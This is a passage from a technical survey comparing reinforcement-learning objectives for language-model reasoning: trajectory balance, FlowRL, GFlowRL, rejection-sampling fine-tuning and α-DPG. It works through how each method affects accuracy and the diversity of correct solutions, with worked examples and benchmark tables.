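Lochab, Li and Zhang also use equations to measure diversity, and report an average score of 0.215 for UCPO and 0.182 for GRPO. Garbled text probably didn't inflate the scores, since the models stayed accurate, but rearranged algebra could still account for some of the difference.

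The bonus and the evaluation should use different measures. If training rewards pairs of responses that a judge assigns to different strategies, the expected bonus among correct answers is proportional to PCMD computed with the same judge, so a rise in that PCMD shows only that the optimization worked. People can audit a sample of the supposed new strategies to check whether they are real.

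## Training with GFlowNet objectives

A generative flow network (GFlowNet) learns to produce each possible output with probability proportional to a weight the designer assigns it. Bonuses for rare solutions affect these probabilities only indirectly, by changing the reward for each correct response. If a response's weight is its reference probability when the verifier accepts it and zero otherwise, a perfectly trained GFlowNet samples from the success-conditioned reference.

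Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced GFlowNets in 2021, and drug discovery was an early use. Chemists want many promising molecules to test, not just the one with the best predicted score. If there are two possible molecules, with rewards of 3 and 1, ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to make only the first, while a GFlowNet makes the first 75% of the time and the second 25%.

The name GFlowNet comes from an analogy to flowing water. A fixed amount of water enters at the start and divides at every choice, and training adjusts the splits until the amount reaching each finished object equals its reward. In a language model, the choices are tokens. The same molecule can be assembled in several orders, so a GFlowNet for molecules also needs a "backward" policy that estimates which order produced it. A language model can generate a given text in only one order, so the possible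 paths form a tree, and *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) confirms that no backward policy is needed in that case.

### The trajectory balance loss

Let $R(y)$ be the weight of response $y$ and $N$ the sum of all the weights for the prompt. The policy should give $y$ the probability $R(y)/N$. Taking logarithms and moving everything to one side gives a quantity that should be zero, and *Trajectory balance* (2022) uses its square as the loss:

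$$\mathcal{L}(y) = \big(\log N_\phi(x) + \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log R(y)\big)^2$$

The expression in brackets, the gap, is positive for a response the policy produces too often and negative for one it produces too rarely. There are too many possible texts to add up their weights, so the method learns the normalizer, $\log N_\phi$, along with the policy. If every gap is zero, the policy matches the target exactly.

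To keep the reference proportions, the weight must be the reference probability times a factor that depends only on the reward. With the factor $e^{v/\beta}$, the target is the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$. On the four-strategy prompt with $\beta = 0.30$, the factor is 28.5 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. A's weight is 0.20 × 28.5 = 5.7, D's is 0.57, and the weights sum to 12.0.

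The earlier trained example, which is correct 95% of the time, has these gaps when the normalizer is exact:

| Response | Target probability | Trained policy | Gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.475 | 0.72 | +0.42 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.285 | 0.20 | −0.35 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.143 | 0.025 | −1.74 | 3.03 |
| D | 0.048 | 0.005 | −2.25 | 5.07 |
| Wrong answers | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

For A, the gap is log 12.0 + log 0.72 − log 5.7 = 0.42. For D, it is log 12.0 + log 0.005 − log 0.57 = −2.25. A sample of D therefore has about 29 times the loss of a sample of A, and because its gap is negative, training on it makes D more common. The ordinary reward gives both samples the same advantage.

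If the reward omits the reference probability and is just $R(y) = e^{v/\beta}$, every correct token sequence has the same weight, so the optimum gives them equal probability, which causes the padding problem described earlier. The omission can also ruin accuracy, because the reference probability keeps gibberish rare. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about $e^{11{,}500}$ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish with a weight of 1. A correct text with a weight of $e^{15}$ is negligible compared with their total weight.

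### A reward of zero has no logarithm

The success-conditioned reference gives wrong answers a weight of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A single wrong sample would make the loss infinite. Practical methods therefore give wrong answers a small positive reward $s$ and correct ones a reward of 1. The target becomes the optimum of a KL penalty with

$$\beta = \frac{1}{\log(1/s)}$$

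For example, $s = 0.035$ corresponds to $\beta = 0.30$ and $s = 0.001$ to $\beta = 0.14$. As with that penalty, some probability stays on wrong answers.

In principle, one could avoid the problem by training only on correct responses and fixing the normalizer at the logarithm of the reference's correct mass. Closing the gap on every correct response would then give exactly the success-conditioned reference. This requires a good estimate of the correct mass for every prompt and samples of every correct solution. A learned normalizer does not work here, because the untrained model already has a gap of zero on every correct response when $\log N_\phi = 0$.

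### On the policy's own samples, the loss is a KL penalty

Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022), in *GFlowNets and variational inference*, proved that when the samples come from the current policy, the average gradient of trajectory balance is twice the gradient of the reverse KL to the target. For a language model the proof is short. The gradient of the squared gap for one sample is $2 \cdot \text{gap} \cdot \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$. The gradient of the reverse KL is

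$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, R/N) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(\log N + \log\pi_\theta(y) - \log R(y))\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The derivative of the logarithm inside the divergence adds another term, but that term averages to zero because probabilities always sum to one.

For the same reason, adding any constant to the gap leaves the average gradient unchanged. The normalizer therefore does not change the average update from the policy's own samples and only reduces noise, as GRPO's group mean does. Whitammer and colleagues show that learning the normalizer by gradient descent amounts to using a running average as the baseline.

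When the target includes the reference policy, this update also equals, up to a scale factor, an ordinary policy gradient with reward $v - \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This reward includes the $K_1$ estimate of the KL penalty, which was the most accurate arrangement that Shah and colleagues tested.

Training with trajectory balance on the policy's own samples can therefore collapse in the same way as KL-penalized training. D's squared gap becomes large only after D has become rare, and by then the policy seldom samples it.

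Any advantage over a KL penalty has to come from elsewhere, possibly from lower gradient variance. When the policy matches the target, every sample's gap is zero, so each update is zero as well as the average. *Trajectory balance* derives a lower variance near this optimum than a plain policy gradient has. But a policy gradient with the KL term in the reward and a suitable baseline also gives zero updates for every sample at the target.

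A more important difference between trajectory balance and reverse KL is how they handle samples that don't come from the current policy. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) explains that trajectory balance remains valid on such samples without importance weights. The reverse-KL gradient needs to weight each sample by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the sampling distribution, and these weights usually make the gradient very noisy.

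Suppose the policy in the trained example learns from a stored set with equal numbers of A, B, C and D. If the loss is half the squared gap, D's logit rises at a rate of 0.56, compared with 0.012 when the samples come from the policy itself. The target is the same in both cases. Importance weights would remove this speedup, because multiplying each D sample by 0.02 and each A sample by 2.88 would restore the slow average update.

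This freedom has limits. The stored set must contain D. If the network cannot close every gap, the choice of samples also affects which gaps it closes. The normalizer now matters too, because an error in it pushes all the stored responses up or down together. Whitammer and colleagues found in experiments that training on more exploratory samples helped most when the target had many modes.

### Earlier GFlowNet training of language models

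Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) extended GFlowNet training to pretrained language models in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*. They used a variant of the loss that also applies the balance condition to parts of a text. They sampled from the policy, from the policy at other temperatures, and from a buffer of past responses.

In their introductory test, they prompted GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, for a random integer between 0 and 100. PPO training made it give valid numbers but left their distribution highly skewed. The KL divergence from the sampling distribution to the uniform one was 3.37 before GFlowNet training with a uniform target and about 0.0001 after. As in MARA's random-number test, every number should have been equally likely, so it made sense to leave out the reference model.

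For text with constraints, they describe the same kind of target as Khalifa and colleagues, in which the language model's probability is multiplied by a constraint function. In their reasoning experiments, they weighted each chain of reasoning by the model's probability of producing it multiplied by the model's probability of then giving the right answer. The second probability acts as a soft verifier that is never zero.

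They tested this on addition and subtraction, with a calculator that handles two numbers at a time. The training set had 1,000 problems and 50 worked demonstrations.

| Training | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers (none in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

The GFlowNet buffer started with the demonstrations, so training could benefit from samples from outside the policy. The table reports accuracy but doesn't show how many ways of solving each problem remained after training.

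Results on formal proofs were weaker. In *Proof Flow*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a small Lean prover on about 1,000 theorems and tested it on 20. Finished proofs received a log reward of 0, errors received −15 or less, and a reward model scored unfinished attempts. The target had no reference term. GFlowNet training clearly improved on the starting model, but supervised fine-tuning on known proofs did as well or better.

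Flow of Reasoning, a 2024 method by Yu, Jiang and colleagues, applied trajectory balance to mathematics and puzzles. It used local search to find more training samples and learned one normalizer for all prompts, although the true normalizer varies with difficulty. At $\beta = 0.30$, its logarithm is 0.03 for a prompt the reference model solves once in a thousand tries and 3.2 for one it solves 90% of the time. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) then separated exploration from learning, so that a large system can keep generating responses while it trains on older ones. This relies on the main theoretical advantage of the loss, which is that it can be used with samples from outside the current policy.

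### How FlowRL and GFlowRL change the loss

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, adapted trajectory balance to long mathematical reasoning. They present it as matching a distribution of rewards instead of maximizing reward. Their final target includes the reference model, so for right-or-wrong rewards it is the KL-penalized optimum, and their own appendix derives an equivalent objective made up of the reward, the reference's log-probability and the policy's entropy. They multiply the reward by 15, which would correspond to a KL coefficient of 1/15, or 0.067, without their other changes. The loss is

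$$w\left(\log N_\phi(x) + \frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 15\,\hat r(y)\right)^2$$

where $|y|$ is the length in tokens, $\hat r$ is the reward after GRPO's group standardization, and $w$ is a clipped importance weight.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, simplified the method after finding FlowRL unstable in larger models. The two methods modify trajectory balance as follows:

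| Change | FlowRL | GFlowRL | Effect on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalizer | A small network that reads the prompt | An average over the sampled group | None on average with equal lengths and the policy's own samples |
| Length normalization | Yes | Yes | Much weaker pull toward the reference, and an advantage for longer correct answers |
| Reward standardization | Within each group | Not in the stated loss | Changes the accuracy but not the shares |
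| Importance weights | Clipped above and below | Capped above | None if every gap can reach zero |
| Clipping of the gap | No | Yes | None at the exact target, but it weakens large corrections |

Length normalization matters most. Zhu and colleagues introduced it because training was unstable with the very large log-probabilities of texts thousands of tokens long. Liu and colleagues show that, for responses of equal length, dividing only this term by the length changes the target in the same way as multiplying the reward by the length. For 1,000-token responses, FlowRL's reward multiplier of 15 therefore becomes 15,000, which corresponds to a KL coefficient of about 0.00007. Group standardization reduces the coefficient further.

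At that strength, the optimum is extremely close to the success-conditioned reference, but the objective barely penalizes departures from the right proportions. If each strategy on the four-strategy prompt were a 1,000-token response, a policy with the reference proportions would outscore the equally accurate trained example by about 0.00001, which an accuracy gain of about 0.001 percentage points would cancel. The experiments on $\beta$ described earlier showed severe collapse even at much larger coefficients. Such a small coefficient may also explain why GFlowRL's accuracy stayed between 36.4% and 38.2% when Liu and colleagues varied its reward multiplier from 1 to 15.

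When lengths vary, the target shifts toward longer responses. Closing every gap gives a correct response the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\delta |y|}$, where $\delta$ is a positive number that makes the probabilities sum to one. If D were twice as long as the other three strategies, its share at the target would be 11% instead of 5%. $\delta$ is larger on harder prompts. If the reference solves a prompt once in a thousand tries, the probability of a rare correct response that is 10% longer than the rest about doubles relative to theirs. Even modest variation in length therefore matters on such prompts, although Liu and colleagues consider the distortion mild because lengths vary only modestly within a group.

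GFlowRL's group average replaces the learned normalizer with

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\big[\lambda\, v(y_i) + \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i) - \log\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i)\big]$$

where $\lambda$ is the reward multiplier, 8 by default, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the slightly older policy that wrote the responses. At the target, every term in the sum equals the true log normalizer. Elsewhere the average is too low by the reverse KL from that policy to the target. For the trained example with $\beta = 0.30$, it would be 2.31 instead of 2.48. The published formula does not divide the log-probabilities by length, although the loss does, so on long responses the two are on different scales.

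The clipping rule limits how much one unusual response can change the policy. Liu and colleagues set a wider limit for positive gaps than for negative ones. In the loss as written, a positive gap means that the policy produces a response too often, so the wider limit allows larger decreases in probability. This contradicts their statement that it lets training raise the probability of under-sampled correct solutions more strongly. Clipping also discards some information about the size of the gap, so once two under-produced solutions both reach the limit, the rarer one no longer gets a larger correction.

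The importance weights in both methods correct for small differences between the current policy and the older one, but do not bring in solutions from an outside source. Zhu and colleagues justify the weights by saying that trajectory balance assumes samples from the current policy, but this claim conflicts with the theory above. Still, removing the weights lowered FlowRL's average accuracy from 35.6% to 26.7%.

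### Accuracy results

Zhu and colleagues trained the base versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics and compared FlowRL with PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE++, a policy-gradient method without a second network. Liu and colleagues added two methods to the comparison: GFlowRL and a version of FlowRL that replaced the learned normalizer with random noise. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks, with 16 responses per problem.

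| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 22.7% |
| REINFORCE++ | 31.5% | 27.1% |
| PPO | 32.0% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 38.3% |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 48.4% |
| FlowRL, random normalizer | 36.2% | 44.7% |
| GFlowRL | 40.9% | 50.4% |

FlowRL had a higher average score than the reward-maximizing methods at both model sizes, but it did not score higher on every benchmark. With the smaller model, it scored 54.5% on AMC 2023, compared with 64.5% for GRPO. For code, Zhu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Its pass@16 on LiveCodeBench was 56.3% with FlowRL, 54.5% with PPO and 52.3% with GRPO. GFlowRL later reached 58.1%.

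Random noise worked as well as the learned normalizer in the 7-billion-parameter model, as the theory predicts for the policy's own samples. Liu and colleagues conclude that the learned normalizer contributes almost nothing, but replacing it lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's score by 3.7 points. With a constant normalizer, the smaller model scored only 25.3%. Length normalization could explain part of this, because it keeps errors in the normalizer from canceling on average. The errors then favor longer responses when the normalizer is too high and shorter ones when it is too low.

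The evidence that the learned normalizer destabilizes training is stronger. In a FlowRL training log, the size of the gradient exceeded one million on 55 of 421 steps, while the gradients for GFlowRL and GRPO stayed below 10. FlowRL failed to converge on Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, two models that activate only part of their network for each token. GFlowRL converged on both and averaged 78.3% and 83.4% on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 75.8% and 82.4% for GRPO. *GFLOWPO* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also found a learned normalizer unstable when training a model to write prompts, and it too uses an estimate from the current batch instead.

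The 5.3-point gain of GFlowRL over FlowRL on the 7-billion-parameter model is harder to interpret, because some of it may come from differences between the two papers' settings. The FlowRL and baseline scores are identical to those that Zhu and colleagues published. They sampled 8 responses per prompt in training and tested at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, meaning that the model chose among the most likely tokens making up 95% of the probability. Liu and colleagues list 16 responses, a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.7.

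The papers also don't compare trajectory balance with a policy gradient that has the same reference term in its reward, at the same strength and with the same length normalization. That comparison would best isolate the effect of the loss, and without it, the gains over GRPO and PPO can't be credited to trajectory balance.

Xiaodong Liu and Jianfeng Gao worked on both FlowRL and GFlowRL, so GFlowRL is not an independent test of FlowRL either. No independent group appears to have reproduced FlowRL's results.

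### Diversity results

Both papers measured diversity by asking a small OpenAI model to rate 16 attempts at each AIME problem from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means at least 14 attempts use essentially the same approach, and a score of 5 means no approach is used in more than three. Zhu and colleagues found that FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO, the highest-scoring baseline. Liu and colleagues reported scores of 1.15 for PPO, 1.21 for GRPO, 2.64 for FlowRL and 3.93 for GFlowRL.

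These differences are large, but the judge rated wrong attempts along with correct ones, so a model could get a high score by failing in many different ways. Only about 13% of the FlowRL version of Qwen2.5-7B's attempts at AIME problems were correct, so roughly 14 attempts in a typical set of 16 were wrong. The papers also give no score for the untrained model, so the results cannot show whether training preserved the variety of its solutions, let alone the proportions in which it produced them.

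*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) criticizes existing evaluations of this kind for not defining diversity and not checking the judge against people. Its judge sorts only correct solutions by approach, and it agreed with human labels on 85% of 80 pairs. For Qwen2.5-3B, the paper estimates that 16 correct solutions to a problem contained an average of 2.30 approaches before training and 1.79 after GRPO. Applying the same count to FlowRL and GFlowRL would show whether their higher scores reflect more approaches.

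Liu and colleagues also tested the methods on a known target distribution, a mixture of three separate clusters in a 100-dimensional space. After 500 steps, GRPO had concentrated on one cluster. FlowRL's samples were spread almost evenly over the space and missed the clusters, whichever normalizer it used. GFlowRL covered several clusters and came closest to the target. This test is the most direct evidence that GFlowRL can match a distribution, but it used no language model or long responses, so it doesn't show the effects of length normalization.

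Coverage on programming problems gives some indirect evidence. Liu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model with GFlowRL and compared it with DeepCoder-14B-Preview, which was trained from the same starting model with a refined version of GRPO. With 16 attempts at each of 408 Codeforces problems, GFlowRL alone solved 108 and DeepCoder alone solved 2. In both examples they print, DeepCoder's failed attempt contains no finished program, so at least part of the difference may come from DeepCoder not completing its answers rather than from strategies it had lost.

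## Fitting the success-conditioned reference with forward and alpha divergences

Trajectory balance on the policy's own samples amounts to reverse KL, which does little to restore a solution once the policy has stopped producing it. Forward KL averages over the target's samples instead. When the target is the success-conditioned reference, those samples are easy to get by drawing responses from the reference model and keeping the ones that pass the verifier.

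### Fine-tuning on the reference's correct responses

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains the policy to imitate these filtered responses. Russo lists the reasoning method STaR and DeepSeek-R1 among its users. The loss for one response is $-\log \pi_\theta(y)$, so the average loss over the target is

$$-\sum_y p^*(y)\log \pi_\theta(y) = H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(p^*)$ does not depend on the policy, so training on these responses minimizes the forward KL from the success-conditioned reference. With unlimited samples and a flexible enough policy, it would recover the reference proportions exactly. It also needs no penalty coefficient.

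Real datasets are small, so a rare solution can easily be missing from them. Strategy D makes up 5% of the correct responses on the four-strategy prompt. The chance that eight correct samples contain no D is $0.95^8$, or about 66%. If D appears once, it makes up 12.5% of the training data for that prompt. To have a 95% chance of including D, we need 59 correct samples, or about 148 draws from the reference. On a prompt that the reference solves once in a thousand tries, collecting 59 correct samples takes about 59,000 draws.

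These errors cancel on average across prompts, which helps if the network learns how often to use each kind of strategy rather than memorizing the stored answers to each prompt. Repeated passes over a fixed dataset make memorization more likely.

The weight of each prompt matters too. When Kruszewski and colleagues prove the link to forward KL, they drop a factor of $1/Z$, which is constant for one prompt but differs between prompts. If a developer draws the same number of responses for every prompt and keeps all the correct ones, a prompt that the reference solves 90% of the time contributes 900 times as much data as one it solves 0.1% of the time. Giving every prompt equal total weight restores the factor.

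### The difference a fixed target makes

In the softmax model, forward KL changes each logit at the rate $p^*_i - \pi_i$. The table compares this rate with the rate under the ordinary reward, at the reference model and at the trained example with probabilities of 0.72, 0.20, 0.025 and 0.005.

| Current policy | Training signal | A's logit | D's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | Ordinary reward | +0.120 | +0.012 |
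| Reference model | Forward KL | +0.300 | +0.030 |
| Trained example | Ordinary reward | +0.036 | +0.00025 |
| Trained example | Forward KL | −0.220 | +0.045 |

Russo proves that, for any model, the first gradient step of fine-tuning on successes equals a step of REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, divided by the success rate. At the reference model, the two updates therefore point in the same direction and differ only in size. REINFORCE then draws new samples from the updated policy, so A appears more often in the data as its lead grows. Fine-tuning keeps the original samples. A's share still rises above 50% at first, but further training on the fixed data lowers it and keeps raising D.

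### What conditioning on success optimizes

Russo also shows that conditioning on success solves a constrained optimization problem exactly. It gives the largest first-order improvement in the success rate within a limited chi-squared distance of the starting policy. If each complete response counts as a single action, this distance is

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1$$

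The limit equals the squared ratio of the standard deviation of the actions' success rates to their mean, which Russo calls action-influence, so nobody has to choose it. On the four-strategy prompt, the standard deviation is 0.49 and the mean is 0.40, so the limit is 1.5. The success-conditioned reference is exactly 1.5 from the reference model. A policy with equal shares is 4.0 away, and so is one that always uses A. The limit therefore allows only one always-correct policy, the one with the reference proportions.

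The same rule holds at every token, where the relative improvement, the chi-squared change in the policy and the action-influence are all equal. If two continuations are equally likely to end in success, conditioning on success does not change the ratio between their probabilities, so it preserves alternative solutions.

Russo also bounds how far an imperfect fit can lower the success rate. For generated text, if the loss exceeds its minimum by $\Delta$, the policy's success rate is within $\sqrt{\Delta/2}$ of the target's. A right-or-wrong verifier allows a tighter bound. Forward KL is then the sum of $-\log P$, where $P$ is the policy's probability of a correct answer, and a divergence between how the target and the policy divide probability among correct answers. That divergence is never negative, so $\Delta$ is at least $-\log P$, and $P$ is at least $e^{-\Delta}$. For $\Delta = 0.02$,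 Russo's bound guarantees a success rate of at least 90%, and the tighter bound guarantees at least 98%.

### Repeating the process

Developers often run several rounds, sampling from the newly trained model each time. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that if each round conditions exactly on success, the success rate converges to the best achievable with the actions that the initial policy could already take, since an action that starts with zero probability never appears.

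For single-step decisions, the probability of an action after $k$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_0 R^k$, where $\pi_0$ is its initial probability and $R$ its expected reward. Actions with equal expected reward therefore keep their initial probability ratio. The number of rounds needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For longer tasks that discount future rewards, the bound on this number grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$, with an exponent that depends on the task.

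Progress can be slow when the rewards are nearly equal. In one of Russo's examples, two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the policy initially chooses them equally often. One round raises its success rate from 50% to only 50.005%. By Brun and Sun's formula, the policy would need about 230 rounds to choose the better option 99% of the time. A verifier that always gives the same response the same mark avoids this problem, because one exact round removes every wrong answer and later rounds change nothing.

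With small samples, however, repeated rounds cause collapse. Suppose each round keeps eight correct samples for a prompt and the model learns their shares perfectly. Two responses from the new model trace back to the same stored sample one time in eight, so the expected PCMD falls by an eighth per round. On the four-strategy prompt, it would fall from 0.635 to 0.33 in five rounds. The same random drift removes gene variants from small populations. Drawing every round's data from the original reference avoids the drift but requires many more samples on hard prompts.

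### Weighting the policy's own samples

KL-DPG minimizes the same forward KL using samples from the current policy, which finds correct answers more often. DPG stands for distributional policy gradient, and Khalifa and colleagues used the method in their work on controlled text. The gradient is

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\left(\frac{p^*(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} - 1\right)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

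The ratio corrects for the difference between the policy and the target. In the trained example, it is 0.69 for A, 1.5 for B, 6 for C and 10 for D, so one sample of D has more weight than fourteen samples of A.

This correction works on average, but only if the policy samples D. If D's probability fell to one in a million, its ratio would be 50,000, and an ordinary training run would probably never sample it. D would still make up 5% of the correct responses sampled from the reference. KL-DPG is therefore more efficient on hard prompts, but its corrections are unreliable for solutions that the policy has almost stopped producing.

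The ratio also requires the reference's correct mass, since $p^* = \pi_{\text{ref}}\,v/Z$. In their main experiments, Kruszewski and colleagues estimated $Z$ from the four responses that the policy had just written for each problem:

$$\hat Z = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)\,v(y_i)}{\pi_\theta(y_i)}$$

They kept the estimate at or above 0.0001. In a separate comparison, they estimated $Z$ in advance from 128 reference samples per problem and found no clear advantage.

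With only four samples, $\hat Z$ is a crude estimate. If the trained example produces three A's and one D, $\hat Z$ is 1.21 instead of 0.40, and D's ratio is 3.3 instead of 10. If only one of the four responses is correct, its ratio is always 4, whether it uses A or D. A group corrects the shares only when it has at least two correct responses with different ratios. Training can still stop at the success-conditioned reference, because every response there has a ratio of 1, but the corrections before that point are weaker than the formula implies.

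### Moving from forward to reverse KL

Alpha divergences form a family that connects the two directions of KL:

$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, p) = \frac{1 - \sum_y \pi(y)^\alpha\, p(y)^{1-\alpha}}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0 this becomes the forward KL, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 it becomes the reverse KL. Kruszewski and colleagues call their training method α-DPG. It builds on f-DPG, a 2023 method by Go and colleagues that handles a still wider family of divergences. In place of the verifier's mark, each response gets a pseudo-reward of

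$$\hat R(y) = \min\left(\left(\frac{p^*(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1,\; M\right)$$

with the limit $M$ set to 10. The method then subtracts the average pseudo-reward of the other responses to the same problem. The table shows the pseudo-rewards for the trained example when $Z$ is known exactly, and the resulting changes to the logits in the softmax model.

| α | A | D | Wrong answer | A's logit | D's logit |
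|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.31 | +9.00 | −1 | −0.220 | +0.045 |
| 0.5 | −0.17 | +2.16 | −1 | −0.064 | +0.011 |
| 0.999 | −0.0004 | +0.0023 | −1 | +0.036 | +0.0003 |

At $\alpha = 0.999$, all correct responses get almost the same pseudo-reward and wrong ones get 1 less, which is the ordinary reward shifted down by one. A's probability then keeps growing relative to D's. At $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, training lowers A's probability, even though A is correct, because the policy already produces it too often.

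The method also resembles a KL penalty when $\alpha$ is close to 1. For a correct response,

$$\left(\frac{p^*}{\pi_\theta}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1 \;\approx\; -(1-\alpha)\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - (1-\alpha)\log Z$$

The first term is the ordinary penalty with a coefficient of $1-\alpha$, and the second term is constant across correct responses to a prompt. So $\alpha = 0.999$ acts like $\beta = 0.001$, except that the penalty applies only to correct responses. Coefficients that small did little to prevent collapse in the bigram experiment.

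If a policy can match the success-conditioned reference exactly, doing so is optimal at every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The choice of $\alpha$ affects the path training takes and, when an exact match is impossible, which policy has the lowest divergence. In Kruszewski and colleagues' three-output example, an even base model is correct 66% of the time and a lopsided policy is correct 90% of the time. The base model is closer to the success-conditioned reference at $\alpha = 0.1$, with a divergence of 0.45 versus 0.56, but the lopsided policy is closer at $\alpha = 0.5$, with 0.58 versus 0.75.

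The limit $M$ keeps rare samples from causing huge updates. At $\alpha = 0$, it takes effect once a solution's probability falls below one-eleventh of its target. If D's probability were 0.00005, its ratio would be 1,000, and the limit would cut the average push on its logit from 0.05 to about 0.0005. The limit therefore brings back part of the original problem, in which the rarest solutions get the weakest corrections.

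Kruszewski and colleagues report that α-DPG is unstable without clipping when $\alpha$ is about 0.5 or lower. This is puzzling because a ratio based on the four-sample estimate can never exceed 4, so the pseudo-reward should never reach 10. Their code may compute the estimate differently from how the paper describes it. Khalifa and colleagues had instead handled instability by keeping a second copy of the model for sampling and updating it only when the new policy seemed closer to the target.

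### The Lean experiment

Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG on formal proofs. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, and used 10,000 solvable problems from the Lean Workbook collection, holding out 200 of them for testing. They trained for 200 steps with 512 proofs per step, then sampled 256 proofs for each test problem.

Their GRPO baseline was Dr. GRPO, which they ran both without a KL penalty and with a strong one ($\beta = 0.1$). They also tested the rank bonus of He and colleagues, a form of pass@k training, and three other policy-gradient methods (RLOO, ReMax and GPG). In the table, a lost problem is one that the starting model solved at least once in 256 attempts and the trained model never solved. The diversity indexes range from 0 to 1.

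| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Problems lost | Tactic diversity | Premise diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 86.5% | – | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Pass@k training | 55.9% | 87.5% | 2 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 4 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.1% | 88.5% | 3 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% | 6 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
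| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 5 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Rank bonus | 67.7% | 86.0% | 7 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| ReMax | 69.6% | 84.5% | 10 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | At least 11 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| RLOO | 70.5% | 81.5% | 15 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 16 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| GPG | 71.8% | 81.0% | 14 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

It is unclear how many problems GRPO loses without a penalty. A chart of individual problems shows 24 lost, but the chart implies a pass@256 of 75.5%, which doesn't match the 81.0% score. That score alone implies a net loss of 11 problems.

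Raising $\alpha$ increases accuracy but reduces coverage, as the theory predicts. At $\alpha = 0.999$, α-DPG behaves much like the policy-gradient methods, while at $\alpha = 0.25$ it keeps about 98% of the starting model's tactic and premise diversity. The pass@256 results for $\alpha = 0.25$ and GRPO without a penalty differ substantially, by 15 of 200 problems.

α-DPG's advantage over other ways of preserving diversity is much less certain. With $\alpha = 0.25$, it solved only three more problems than GRPO with the strong KL penalty, and its pass@1 was 1.3 points higher. Compared with the starting model, it gained seven problems and lost three, which could easily be chance. Pass@256 also differed between neighboring settings, from 86.0% at $\alpha = 0.96$ to 81.5% at 0.97, which suggests that noise accounts for several problems in any comparison.

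The methods also differed in their training settings. The pass@k and rank-bonus runs used 16 problems per step with 32 proofs each, while the others used 128 problems with four proofs each. Over 200 steps, the first two runs therefore sampled problems only 3,200 times, compared with 25,600 for the rest. Pass@k training also used half the learning rate. These settings may explain why pass@k training hardly changed the model.

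The results on recovering the success-conditioned reference are encouraging but incomplete. A perfect fit would solve nearly every solvable problem on the first attempt, but forward-KL training reached a pass@1 of only 61.8%. The diversity indexes cover all 256 attempts, including failed ones, and no measurement compares the proportions of different correct proofs with those in the reference. On one problem examined more closely, the GRPO-trained model wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts.

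Kruszewski and colleagues suggest raising $\alpha$ gradually during training to test whether the diversity at low $\alpha$ comes from the training path or the final optimum. They left this experiment for later, along with tests on code and larger model families.

### Adding forward KL as a penalty

Fitting the success-conditioned reference by forward KL is different from rewarding correct answers and adding a forward-KL penalty toward the unfiltered reference. The penalized objective is

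$$P - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

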